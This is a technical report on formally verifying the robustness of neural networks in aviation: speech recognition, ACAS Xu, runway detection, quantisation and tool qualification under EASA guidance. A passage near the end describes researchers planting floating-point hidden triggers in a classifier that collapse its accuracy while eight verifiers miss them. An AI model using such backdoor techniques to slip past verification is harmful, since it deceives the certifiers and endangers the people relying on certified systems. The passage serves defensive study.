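The speech system turns spoken instructions from air traffic controllers into text. Engineers measure its accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The target was 10%. The partners tested Kaldi, an established speech-recognition toolkit, and Wav2Vec, a large neural network that uses the context of each word.

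The consortium used Saimple to add a small disturbance at every instant of a recording and check whether the words in Wav2Vec's transcript stayed the same. It knew of no earlier use of formal methods on speech recognition and calls the experiment a "world premiere". It tested disturbances from 0.00001 to 0.008 in amplitude. The largest is 0.8% of full volume if the recording uses the usual scale, which peaks at 1. The result covers only two words in one recording, "thank" and "you", which remained in the transcript at every level tested. The partners wanted to find the level at which the words would change, but the server reached its limits first.

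The relevance analysis linked each word to the parts of the recording that contributed to it. In one recording, the network transcribed "I report when ready" as "and report when ready", and based the wrong word on more of the sound than expected. The consortium thinks such analyses could eventually help designers find weaknesses, but says nobody can interpret them reliably yet.

For LM-13 the partners shortened 3,595 test recordings in steps of 5% to imitate faster speech. Both systems did relatively well up to a reduction of 25%, after which Kaldi deteriorated faster. Kaldi also failed on recordings with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents, with average word error rates of 88% to 91% before any disturbance. Speeding up these recordings could hardly raise the error rates further, so the combined test shows little about how accent and speed interact. The tested accents also differ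 from the French and Chinese accents that EASA's slides list as a requirement.

Some disturbances can't be produced by altering existing recordings. A computer can speed up a voice, but a stronger accent requires new speakers, and recordings from other sources introduce their own biases. The consortium recommends an empirical approach for these cases and accepts that the results would be subjective.

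Retraining was the hardest part. The large version of Wav2Vec did not fit into the GPU's 16 gigabytes of memory, and the partners estimated that training it once on the CPU would take 2,000 days. The smaller version took 10 hours to train on the GPU at the lowest batch setting, but the resulting networks had word error rates of around 100%, compared with 35% for the initial model. Even if they had worked, retraining a hundred times to study stability would have taken about six weeks.

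### Drone collision avoidance

ACAS Xu advises a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. The advice originally comes from large lookup tables, and 45 neural networks are meant to reproduce it with far less storage. Each network takes five numbers that describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible actions.

The partners used Nnenum, an academic tool that combines approximate shapes with exact case-splitting. Exact splitting is practical here because the networks are small. The public versions, which researchers have used as a benchmark for years, have only 300 hidden neurons each.

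The partners checked ten properties, each stating what the networks must do within a certain range of inputs. Nnenum proved seven of them and refuted the other three with counterexamples, including 35 for the second property. Because the tool is exact, it left none undecided.

The consortium overstates the case when it argues that these networks are almost automatically stable because they consist of linear pieces. A linear piece can be steep. With y = 1,000 × ReLU(x), for example, an input change of 0.01 can change the output by 10. The chosen action can also switch suddenly when two scores are nearly equal.

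It also states that the edge cases need no separate robustness test because the operating domain has clear limits and the engineers can cover all of it. That argument depends on the proofs covering the whole domain. Three of the ten properties failed, and six of the ten concern a single network each.

For safety, the two aircraft must stay apart over a series of decisions. Each published counterexample consists of one set of inputs and the network's scores for it, so each verdict applies to a single decision. To show that the aircraft stay apart throughout, engineers would have to add a model of how both aircraft move and repeat the analysis step by step, which the consortium calls reachability analysis.

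Nnenum also doesn't divide a failing range into safe and unsafe parts. The partners would have liked it to, because a designer could then add a fallback for the unsafe part and keep the network for the rest.

### The recommended order, and what it costs

The outcome of a formal analysis depended more on the disturbance than on the size of the network. The crater classifier is tiny, but most proofs failed when every pixel in the input image could change by two grey levels. The analysis of YOLOv5, which has more than 21 million parameters, succeeded when the pixels in a small patch could change by one level. The consortium told EASA that formal methods give meaningful results if engineers can specify the disturbance precisely and it does not affect every input value at once. The trials used different networks and tools, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

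The consortium recommends combining the methods. Before any testing, the applicant states its robustness goals and the metrics for judging whether the model meets them. The disturbances to test come from the operational design domain. For example, the sky never appears at the bottom of images from a fixed forward-facing camera, so rotating the images by 180° would test a situation that can't occur.

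Statistical tests come next because they are the easiest to set up and give a first picture of the model's behaviour. The consortium also proposes them for LM-11, by training on different slices of the data. For LM-12, it proposes formal methods to cover small changes under normal conditions. For LM-13, it proposes statistical tests, which can explore the limits of the domain, and expert-built scenarios for dangerous situations that no data set contains. If the model misses a goal, the engineers go back to an earlier step, for example to collect more data or change the network.

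Formal results can also guide these repairs. Numalis suggests measuring, for each training example, the largest disturbance that provably leaves the network's answer unchanged. If this limit is unusually low, the example may be mislabelled, as some of the heart rhythms were. If a whole class has low limits, the engineers can add data that separates it better from neighbouring classes and measure again. For disturbances that matter in operation, they can add disturbed images to the training set and repeat the proofs on the retrained network.

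The consortium's strongest warning about cost concerns LM-11. It says the objective is almost impossible to meet for large speech networks without powerful infrastructure, which many smaller companies can't afford. A regulator checking the result might need access to the applicant's computers or an equivalent system of its own. EASA planned to clarify this point, among others, after the project.

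The consortium notes that whether statistical tests find a bad input depends partly on chance, and that formal results for large networks are only local. Because empirical methods treat the model as a black box and give less confidence, the consortium would consider them for functions of low criticality. At the closing event, EASA concluded that formal methods can be used to show the stability of machine-learning models, subject to limits on scale.

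## Formal verification tried on runway-detection networks

None of the formal analyses in EASA's public reports covers a network that detects runways. Researchers outside EASA's projects have tried to verify such networks, mostly with the Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset (LARD), a public collection of real and synthetic images of runways as a pilot would see them on approach. They obtained proofs, but only for small images and simple networks, and for disturbances much smaller than those a landing camera encounters.

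### Proofs about the box around the runway

In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA verified a network that, like Daedalean's runway detector, draws a box around the runway. They use "stability" in EASA's sense.

A predicted box is scored by its intersection over union with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The property requires a score of at least 0.5 for every disturbed version of an image. This is a loose requirement, since a box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left still scores 0.5.

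The proof starts with the bound-propagation tool Auto-LiRPA, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each of the four box coordinates. A formula then gives the worst score of any box within those bounds.

Suppose the true box measures 10 × 10 pixels and each predicted coordinate is at most 1 pixel off. Interval arithmetic bounds each area separately. The shared area is at least 8 × 8 = 64 and the predicted box covers at most 12 × 12 = 144, so the score is at least 64 / (100 + 144 − 64) = 0.36, and the proof fails. This bound is too low because it combines the shared area of the smallest possible box with the total area of the largest. The lowest score actually possible comes from the 8 × 8 box inside the true one, which scores 64 / 100 = 0.64, so the property holds. Cohen and colleagues derived a formula for this exact worst case, which raised the share of runway images for which they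 could prove the property from 25% to 97% at their smallest listed noise level.

Cohen and colleagues' network has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and takes colour images of 256 × 256 pixels, or 196,608 values. That is four times as many as in the runway extractor's crop and about 0.5% of what Daedalean's detector receives. The layer sizes imply about 17 million parameters, nearly all in one layer, but the network is easier to verify because it has few layers and returns a single box. Ducoffe explains that bound propagation is more accurate when it works backwards from the outputs, but this does not scale to networks with many outputs. Cohen and colleagues leave detectors of the YOLO family, and the step that discards duplicate boxes, to future work.

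When every pixel value could change independently by up to ε, they proved 97% of the images stable at ε = 0.0004, 75% at 0.0006, 28% at 0.0008 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even 0.001 is only about a quarter of a grey level.

A camera that records 256 grey levels cannot directly produce a change this small, but shrinking the picture can. LARD images have about 3,000 × 2,000 pixels, so each value in the small picture stands for about 90 original pixels. If the software averages those pixels, independent noise with a standard deviation of one grey level falls to about a tenth of a level. About a third of the values would then change by more than a budget of 0.1 grey levels.

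Cohen and colleagues had more success with brightness changes, which shift every pixel by the same amount. They proved 94% of the images stable for a shift of one grey level and 67% for a shift of two. For changes in contrast, they proved 82.5% stable at 1% and 38% at 3%.

The sample was only 40 synthetic images of one airport, Reykjavík, in clear weather and between 0.33 and 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. The percentages for noise and brightness match whole numbers of images out of 36, so four images were probably excluded before the proofs, perhaps because the network's box was already wrong. Cohen and colleagues do not report any adversarial attacks on the images they could not prove stable, so some of those may be stable. Ducoffe used such attacks on a much smaller network that predicts stress in aircraft structures from 216 inputs. The attacks showed that about 45% of the test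 points were unstable, and few points then remained undecided.

Distance also affected the results. Along one approach, a brightness change of half a grey level reduced the guaranteed score to 0.34 on an image taken far from the runway. The same error lowers the score more for a small box than for a large one. If a box is 2 pixels off both horizontally and vertically, the score falls to 0.39 for a box of 8 × 8 pixels and to 0.74 for one of 26 × 26. Cohen and colleagues suggest adding a safety net or training the network to have tighter bounds. They leave open the distance from which a detector should be stable.

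### From the box to the aircraft's position

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) formally analyses the networks used after the detector, which label the pixels of an image so that other software can estimate an aircraft's position and orientation during landing. The team came from Imperial College London, Boeing and the company Safe Intelligence. According to Cohen and colleagues, who compare the two sets of results, all the proofs succeeded at a noise budget of 10⁻⁸, about 400,000 times smaller than a grey level, but none succeeded at 10⁻³.

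Cohen and colleagues combine the two analyses by taking the smaller budget for each disturbance, a method they call naive. It leaves a gap in the proof, because a disturbance can move the first network's box by a third of its width without violating the first property. The second network then receives a different crop, which its proof does not cover. To connect the two proofs, engineers would have to verify the second network on every crop that the first could produce.

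Another gap is between errors in pixels and errors in metres. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) describes how to turn a requirement on the estimated position into a classification property that existing tools can check. Each keypoint, such as a runway corner, gets its own error allowance. The paper names runway detection as a possible application and notes that separate allowances make the method conservative, so it can reject networks that meet the requirement.

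### Proofs about camera movement

When turbulence moves an aircraft's camera, thousands of pixels in the image change at once, but a few numbers can describe the pattern. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove properties about camera movement. The researchers work at Joby Aviation, an aircraft developer, and Safe Intelligence.

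When a camera shifts or turns, a formula called a homography gives the new position of every point in its picture of a flat scene. A runway and the ground around it are nearly flat, so the formula suits landing images. The researchers trace how each pixel's value changes over the allowed range of movement and enclose that curve between straight lines. They then use VENUS, an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming, to check whether any picture within those lines changes the network's answer.

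Researchers tried formal verification on a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between continuing the approach and going around. To suit current verification tools, they shrank images from the LARD dataset to 32 × 32 pixels and used a small network from a verification competition. They counted a runway as visible if it covered more than 25 pixels, and they left out most of the harder cases. Even so, the classifier missed 26 of 187 visible runways and reported a runway in 36 of 469 images without one.

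Verification proved the classifier robust to camera shifts of 10 centimetres on 16% of the images it got right, and to rotations of 1° on 1% of them. Both movements are small. For a level camera 100 metres above the ground, a 10-centimetre shift moves the picture by at most about 0.02 pixels at this resolution. One degree of roll moves the edge of the picture by about 0.3 pixels. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which also deals with vision-based landing, gives an operating range of 10° of roll and yaw in either direction.

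The low percentages may partly reflect loose bounds, though Durand and colleagues take them as a sign of vulnerability to camera motion. In their tests on standard benchmarks, they allowed the bounds on each pixel to lie up to 0.01 (about 2.5 grey levels) further from the true curve than necessary. If they kept this setting for the runway classifier, each proof also had to cover changes of that size in every pixel, and a shift of 10 centimetres would change most pixels by less. They report no camera positions at which the runway classifier's answer changes, so it is unclear how many of the unproved images would fail.

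No computing time is reported for the runway classifier. For networks that classify everyday photographs of the same size, computing the pixel bounds on a laptop took 31 minutes on average, and the solver took another 41 seconds. At the same rate per pixel, computing the bounds would take about 8 hours for one 128 × 128 crop and about six months for the 520 images of one landing approach. Engineers could divide this work among many computers, because the method handles each pixel separately.

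### A search through the whole landing chain

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) used a full-sized network but did not formally prove its robustness. They tested a complete chain on 100 images from the newer version of LARD, varying camera roll and contrast. The detector, YOLOv8-Pose, finds the runway's four corners, and a solver then computes the camera position from which the corners would appear in those places. They use "robustness" for everything from light turbulence to 30° of bank, so their meaning is closer to EASA's robustness in adverse conditions than to stability.

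Because only two numbers describe the disturbance, a search can cover its whole range. The search program, GeoRobust, divides the range into rectangles, runs the chain at one point in each, and keeps subdividing those that could still contain the worst case. With up to 10° of roll and contrast factors between 0.7 and 1.4, the median of the largest position errors it found passed 1,000 metres within two seconds. The usual kind of adversarial attack, which follows the slope of the error, stopped at about 500 metres and did worse than random sampling. A failed attack of this kind is therefore not good evidence of robustness to camera movement.

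The limit of 1,000 metres is far too generous for landing, since Daedalean's system operates over only about 3 kilometres. Even without any disturbance, the chain had a median error of about 200 metres on 1,000 images. When the network missed the runway, Theau and Ducoffe entered an error of 5,000 metres, so some of the failures are missing outputs, which a landing system would detect, rather than wrong positions.

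Theau and Ducoffe describe the range in which their attacks fail as "a guaranteed robustness zone", but failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. Testing at regular intervals could provide a proof if engineers knew how fast the error can change with roll. If the rate never exceeded 100 metres per degree, 41 runs at half-degree steps would cover the range from −10° to 10°, and the error between two steps could exceed the larger of its neighbours by at most 25 metres. Theau and Ducoffe show that such a limit exists if the detector always selects the same candidate runway and the solver's equations stay well behaved. They do not calculate the limit, and it would not hold where the error jumps to 5,000 metres when the network loses the runway. Their next step is to apply formal verifiers to the part of the range where the search still predicts the worst case, which shrank to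 less than 20% after ten rounds.

At distances under 2,600 metres, a roll of about 15° was enough to make at least 90% of the images fail, while most of the more distant images failed only at about 30°. Cohen and colleagues found the opposite pattern with distance, but they used a different network, disturbance and measure of error.

| Study | Network | Input | Disturbance | Images proved | Time per image |
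| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | Six layers, one box | 256 × 256, colour | Every value changes independently | 97% at 0.1 grey levels, 28% at 0.2 | Published only as a chart |
| Cohen and colleagues | Same | Same | Brightness | 94% at 1 grey level, 67% at 2 | Published only as a chart |
| Cohen and colleagues | Same | Same | Contrast | 82.5% at 1%, 38% at 3% | Published only as a chart |
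| Durand and colleagues | Small classifier | 32 × 32 | Camera shift of 10 cm | 16% | About 32 minutes for other networks with this input size |
| Durand and colleagues | Same | Same | Camera rotation of 1° | 1% | Same |
| Theau and Ducoffe | YOLOv8-Pose and position solver | Not stated | Roll and contrast | None, as they searched for failures | Up to 5 seconds |

The contrast changes covered by the proofs are much smaller than those expected in flight. Theau and Ducoffe treat a change of −30% to +40% as realistic, while Cohen and colleagues could prove robustness to a 3% change for only 38% of their images. For a disturbance with a single parameter, engineers could narrow this gap by splitting the range and proving each part separately. A brightness range of 50 grey levels would need 50 proofs per image, each covering one level, although some might fail. Splitting does not help when 196,608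 pixel values vary independently. For EASA's dent detector, the proofs at one grey level covered only a small patch of each image.

### An estimator built from the camera's geometry

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, avoid having to verify a large trained network. Their camera is an event-based sensor that produces black-and-white images, in which the runway's two edges appear as lines. They can calculate from the camera's geometry which pixels the lines will cover for any aircraft position. They write this calculation as a neural network with hand-chosen weights so that they can apply tools that bound a network's outputs.

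The method divides the possible aircraft positions into small regions. For each region, it computes every pixel that the runway lines could touch and builds a mask that erases all the others. In flight, a filter checks whether the lines left after masking have the right geometry for that region. A trained network then estimates the position from the cleaned image. If the estimate lies outside the matching region, the system uses the region's centre instead. A wrong estimate from the network therefore cannot push the position error past the guaranteed bound, which depends on the size of the regions.

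The guarantee covers whole regions of positions instead of sample images, but the number of regions grows quickly. Dividing a space 3,000 metres long, 500 metres wide and 300 metres high into 10-metre steps, and 8° of pitch into 1° steps, gives 3.6 million regions. Their masks would occupy about 7 gigabytes at 128 × 128 pixels. Santa Cruz and Shoukry model only these four variables. Adding roll and yaw, each from −10° to 10° in steps of 1°, would multiply the number of regions by 400 and require about 3 terabytes.

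They also assume that nothing else in the image touches the pixels near the runway or resembles a runway. In Florida, Daedalean's system encountered a parallel runway and a river with two bridges. A later study in the same line of work, *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026), adds a certified object detector for cluttered scenes but demonstrates the method on a traffic sign.

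### Checking each output in flight

Engineers can also check each of the network's outputs at runtime instead of formally verifying the network. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) do this in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, using a network that finds the four runway corners in a 224 × 224 pixel crop. The researchers worked mainly at Stanford University, with funding from Airbus's innovation centre A³.

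For each runway corner, the network returns a position and an uncertainty estimate. A solver finds the aircraft position that best fits the corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. The system then calculates where the corners should appear from that position. It adds up the squared differences from the network's corners, scaled by the predicted uncertainties, and rejects the result if the sum is too large. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, to find faulty satellite signals.

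The four corners provide eight numbers, and estimating the aircraft's position and orientation uses up six, leaving two for the check. If the uncertainties are accurate and the errors follow a normal distribution, the sum exceeds a value s with probability e^(−s/2). A limit of 9.2 would therefore reject 1% of good images.

Valentin and colleagues tested the check on LARD images by shifting predicted corners 184 metres along the runway, to imitate a mistake their network had made about the runway's far end. The sums for the shifted corners were clearly separate from those for normal predictions, but the test covered only one artificial fault of one size. The network's uncertainty estimates were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. Their models process 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. *From Keypoints to Predictive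 Distributions* (2026) describes a related method that adds uncertainty estimates to YOLO-Pose models after training, and applies it to landing.

The monitor needs no perturbation budget because it checks the image the camera actually took, whatever disturbed it. But it can only reject a bad answer, and it misses corner errors that are consistent with one another. If a disturbance moves all four corners three pixels to the left, the solver can fit almost all of the shift with a slightly different heading, so the sum stays small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and cannot detect the fault if they are perfectly correlated.

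## Whether a proof still holds on the aircraft's computer

Valentin and colleagues' runtime check uses whatever numbers the aircraft's computer produces. A robustness proof concerns a mathematical function that a tool analyses on the ground, but the network that flies is a converted copy of that function on different hardware. In CoDANN II, Cima and colleagues examine the move from one to the other for a traffic detection system. Most of their argument covers neural networks in general, so it also applies to the runway extractor.

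### How conversion changes a network

After training a network, engineers export it to a neutral file format, then compile it into instructions for the flight hardware. Each step can introduce errors. For example, two programs may implement convolution with different default settings or treat the edges of an image differently. When a conversion can be reversed, Cima and colleagues suggest converting the result back and comparing it with the original.

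Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer digits, changes the function itself. By Cima and colleagues' estimate, an object detector that processes six 12-megapixel images a second can need about ten trillion operations a second and 100 million parameters. Those parameters take up 400 megabytes as 32-bit numbers but only 100 megabytes as 8-bit integers, and some hardware is also much faster with integers. A common rule for 8 bits is

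Q(x) = round(x / s) − z, with s = (β − α) / 255,

where α and β are the ends of the range that the integers must cover, and z shifts the result into the available integers. For weights between −1 and 1, the step s is about 0.0078, so rounding moves each weight by at most 0.0039.

A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the rounding errors in a neuron's weights shift its sum in the same direction. If the neuron adds 1,000 inputs that all equal 1, the worst-case shift is 3.9, while random errors typically shift the sum by only about 0.07.

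Values outside the range can cause larger errors than rounding does. In static quantisation, engineers run a representative set of images through the network, record the intermediate values and use them to fix the ranges in advance. If they set a range of 0 to 6 and an unusual image produces a 7, the converted network replaces it with 6. That error of 1 is about 85 times the largest rounding error within the range.

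Pruning also changes the function the network computes. It removes parts of the network, and engineers usually retrain after each round, which alters the remaining weights, so the pruned network differs more from the original with every round.

### What each kind of closeness does to a proof

Cima and colleagues list conditions a conversion might satisfy. The strongest is that the converted network gives exactly the same output as the original for every input, so every proof about the original still holds. Some optimisations meet this condition, such as replacing 20 × 3 × 2 with 120 before the program runs, but quantisation generally does not.

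A weaker condition is that the two outputs differ by less than a fixed amount for every input. Call this amount ε′, to keep it apart from the perturbation budget ε. (Cima and colleagues write it as ε.) Let f be the trained network, g its converted version, x a recorded runway crop and x′ a disturbed copy within the budget. Going from g(x) to g(x′) by way of f gives

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x′) − f(x′)‖ + ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε′ + δ + ε′.

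The proof bounds the middle term by δ, and the conversion adds less than ε′ on each side, so a proved variation of δ becomes at most δ + 2ε′.

Suppose a tool proves that a change of one grey level in every pixel value moves the extractor's vanishing point by at most 2 pixels, and conversion moves it by less than 0.5 pixels. The converted network's vanishing point then moves by less than 3 pixels, because conversion can add an error on each of the two images. The movement gets close to 3 only if the two errors are in opposite directions. For example, the trained network might give heights of 40 and 42 pixels for the two images, and the converted one 39.6 and 42.4, a difference of 2.8. If the requirement allows at most 2.5 pixels, the engineers have to prove a limit of 1.5 pixels on the trained network or find a more accurate conversion.

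The conversion error counts only once if the property compares the output with a fixed value, such as the true box in Cohen and colleagues' property for runway detection. In the earlier example of a 10 × 10 box, coordinates up to 1 pixel off still gave a score of at least 0.64, above the required 0.5. If conversion adds half a pixel of error to each coordinate, the worst box shrinks to 7 × 7 pixels and scores 0.49, so the proof no longer guarantees the property.

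The weakest condition limits only the average difference over the images expected in operation. Two networks that agree on 1,999 images and differ by 100 pixels on the next have an average difference of 0.05 pixels. No amount added to δ can cover this, because g could misplace the vanishing point by 100 pixels on every image within one grey level of x and the average would barely change. A bound on the average difference therefore preserves no worst-case claim, although it can carry over a statistical guarantee about average error.

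### Proving a limit on the conversion error

The derivation uses the closeness of f and g only at x and at the disturbed images around it, so engineers need the limit ε′ to hold only inside the boxes that their proofs cover. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) presents a tool that tries to prove such a limit on the difference between a network and its quantised version.

The tool tracks the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. A simpler method computes each network's output range and subtracts one from the other, but if both outputs lie between 10 and 14, it can only limit the difference to 4, even if the networks never differ by more than 0.1. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on an 8-bit version of one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with each input varying by up to 3 steps on the 8-bit scale. The layer-by-layer analysis proved 24 of 25 error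 limits, and subtraction proved none.

When that analysis is inconclusive, the tool passes both networks to an exact mixed-integer solver. With an hour per task, the solver raised the share of tasks settled from 60% to 89% on the ACAS Xu network and four classifiers of handwritten digits. The largest digit classifier, with about 4 million parameters, required too much computation for this step. Layer-by-layer analysis alone proved 27 of 150 limits for its 8-bit version, averaging more than four minutes each on a 96-core machine. That classifier's input has 784 pixels, far fewer values than the runway extractor's crop.

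In the same experiments, coarser rounding also made a network less robust. Reducing the smallest digit classifier to 4 bits lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 96.9% to 96.4%. But as Zhang and colleagues enlarged the boxes around 30 test images, the 4-bit version became less robust and its quantisation error grew, while the 8-bit version remained robust and its error hardly changed. They suspect that coarse rounding amplifies small disturbances, although they tested this on only one network.

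### Repeating the evidence on the converted network

Cima and colleagues also suggest skipping the comparison and establishing the guarantee directly on the converted network. This suits a statistical bound, which does not depend on how the network was obtained. The engineers only have to run their test images on the flight computer. At six images a second, 100,000 images take about 4.6 hours, and the measured error includes the effects of the compiler, the rounding and the hardware. Cima and colleagues note drawbacks, such as the flight computer's low speed and a less direct link to the training process.

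They add that similar considerations would apply to other properties, which is optimistic for a robustness proof. Nobody can run the computer on every image in a box, so a tool has to analyse a description of the converted network, and that description is more complicated than the original network's. A ReLU neuron is either off or on, but a quantised neuron can also be stuck at the largest integer, so ten uncertain neurons can have 59,049 combinations of states instead of 1,024. Rounding also turns each straight line into a staircase, which the tool has to represent exactly or enclose in looser bounds. After a successful proof, the engineers still need evidence that the hardware behaves as described.

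Cima and colleagues recommend quantising and pruning the network during training instead of afterwards, which makes it easier to apply a proof to the version on the aircraft. In quantisation-aware training, the network computes with 32-bit numbers but rounds them as the flight version will. The later conversion loses little or nothing, so a proof about the trained network with its simulated rounding comes much closer to covering the network that flies.

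### Rounding errors and the order of addition

Verification tools also round their own numbers. Carefully designed ones round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the interval between them still contains the exact mathematical result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that such an interval can still miss the result that a real computer produces.

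A proof can fail on the aircraft's computer because the order of additions affects the result. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, which rounds to 2²⁴. If a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it again, the result is 512. If the computer starts with 2²⁴, each added 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting 2²⁴ at the end gives 0. A tool that follows the first order encounters no rounding and proves that the result is exactly 512. That is true for real numbers but false on a computer that uses the second order.

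Szász and colleagues built neurons of this kind into a digit classifier as hidden triggers. The classifier was normally 98.11% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 0.11% when a trigger fired. One version failed on a graphics processor when it processed images one at a time, but worked when it processed ten at once. Eight verifiers, run in ten configurations, all missed the trigger that reacts to 32-bit or 64-bit precision. They also all missed the trigger with 512 ones, though none of the deployment environments tested set that one off. The verifiers included β-CROWN, as well as DeepZ and DeepPoly, which use the same kinds of shape that EASA's contractors used on the crater classifier. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already presented ways to find cases where two verifiers give unsound results.

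These networks were sabotaged on purpose, and an ordinary network is unlikely to contain such weights. If a neuron adds 1,000 terms whose absolute values total 500 pixels, 32-bit arithmetic gives a result within about 0.03 pixels of the exact sum, whatever the order of addition. Errors from earlier layers add to this, but in a network that was not sabotaged, the total rounding error is probably much smaller than the effect of 8-bit quantisation. Engineers could include the rounding error in ε′ if they can prove a limit on it.

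Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they expect a solution to depend on strong assumptions about the flight computer. If the computer always adds in the same known order, with known precision and rounding, a bound-propagation tool that follows that order is sound for it. Such an order is difficult to guarantee on graphics processors, which split the work among thousands of units. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem, since integer sums come out the same in any order as long as they do not overflow. Quantising the network to integers therefore makes the onboard computation easier to describe exactly, although it takes the network further from the trained one.

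### Qualifying the verifier

A faulty verifier can report a proof that does not exist, and its output may look no different from a correct one. DO-178C handles this risk through tool qualification, which means producing evidence that a tool is dependable for its intended use. An applicant needs it when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody checks the output. The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5. It depends on the assurance level of the software and on three criteria, as tables such as the one from Rapita Systems set out:

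| Criterion | Tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | It automates verification and could miss an error, and the applicant uses its output to justify dropping or reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | It could miss an error within its intended use | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

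A compiler that turns the network into flight code meets criterion 1. The training environment arguably does too, because it produces the network. Cima and colleagues think qualifying the training environment might be impossible, given its proprietary drivers and its size (TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ source files in April 2021). They suggest that extensive testing of the resulting network might reduce the requirements on the training environment.

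A robustness verifier adds nothing to the flight code, so criterion 2 or 3 applies. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that these criteria split the older category of "verification tools" according to the certification credit claimed. Criterion 3 applies if the proof covers only the robustness analysis that the tool automates, and criterion 2 applies if the applicant also uses the proof to skip other verification, such as tests with disturbed images on the flight computer. Cima and colleagues' table omits this distinction, but AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* includes it. For the runway extractor at level C, where it advises a pilot, both criteria require TQL-5. At level A, in an autonomous aircraft, a verifier that replaces tests would need TQL-4.

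Applicants have few precedents to follow. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that formal-methods tools have rarely been qualified. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues tried two approaches with Kind 2, a tool that checks conventional software models. They prepared a qualification package for the tool itself, and they also had it produce a proof certificate, a record of its proof that a separate qualified program can check. With the second approach, Kind 2 needs no qualification.

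The two-neuron network from the opening section shows how a certificate could work for a neural network. With ε = 0.6, the claim is that y never exceeds 1.2, and the certificate gives a short argument for each combination of neurons being on or off. If both are on, y = 2x₂, which is at most 1.2. If only h₁ is on, then x₁ ≤ x₂, so y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₂, again at most 1.2. If only h₂ is on, y cannot be positive. Both can be off only if x₁ ≤ 0, but x₁ is at least 0.4. A checker only has to confirm these inequalities and that no combination is missing, so it can be much simpler than the program that found them. But for a large network, the certificate may contain millions of cases. The checker also works from the same description of the network as the verifier, so it cannot detect whether the flight computer adds the numbers in a different order.

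## How EASA and the FAA treat robustness results as evidence

EASA asks applicants to verify that a network is stable and robust but leaves the choice of method open. It calls formal methods promising for part of that work but does not require proofs. The FAA has sponsored a study in which GE Aerospace engineers and colleagues build a safety argument for a runway network at the highest assurance level without reporting a proof.

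### From studies to guidance

The studies have no regulatory force of their own. CoDANN II states that its content is not binding advice and creates no expectation of approval. The MLEAP conclusions are the consortium's own, and EASA does not recommend any particular method on the basis of ForMuLA.

The results reach applicants mainly through EASA's Concept Paper (Issue 02, March 2024). In it, EASA draws on the 2020 Daedalean report to explain the stability of learning algorithms, and says it expects the MLEAP results to refine its advice on robustness. The Concept Paper is not a regulation either. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives and not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", and does not promise approval to applicants who follow it. Most objectives begin with "The applicant should", and the notes below them describe only "anticipated" means of compliance.

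Until formal rules exist, EASA may refer to the paper in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant and the agency will handle an issue the existing rules do not settle. An applicant could therefore have to address the paper's objectives without knowing which evidence will satisfy them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them.

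### The objectives on stability and robustness

EASA sets separate objectives for stability and for robustness in adverse conditions, once for the trained model and again for the inference model. Other objectives cover the learning algorithm, the conversion between the two models, and the completeness of the checks.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Formal methods in EASA's notes on the objective |
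| --- | --- | --- |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithms | No mention |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over the whole operational design domain | No mention |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | "Promising", but "limited to local evaluations" |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained model is complete | No mention |
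| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion has not adversely altered the model's defined properties | An example of methods "expected to be necessary" |
| IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the inference model | No mention |
| IMP-10 | Verify the robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions | No mention |

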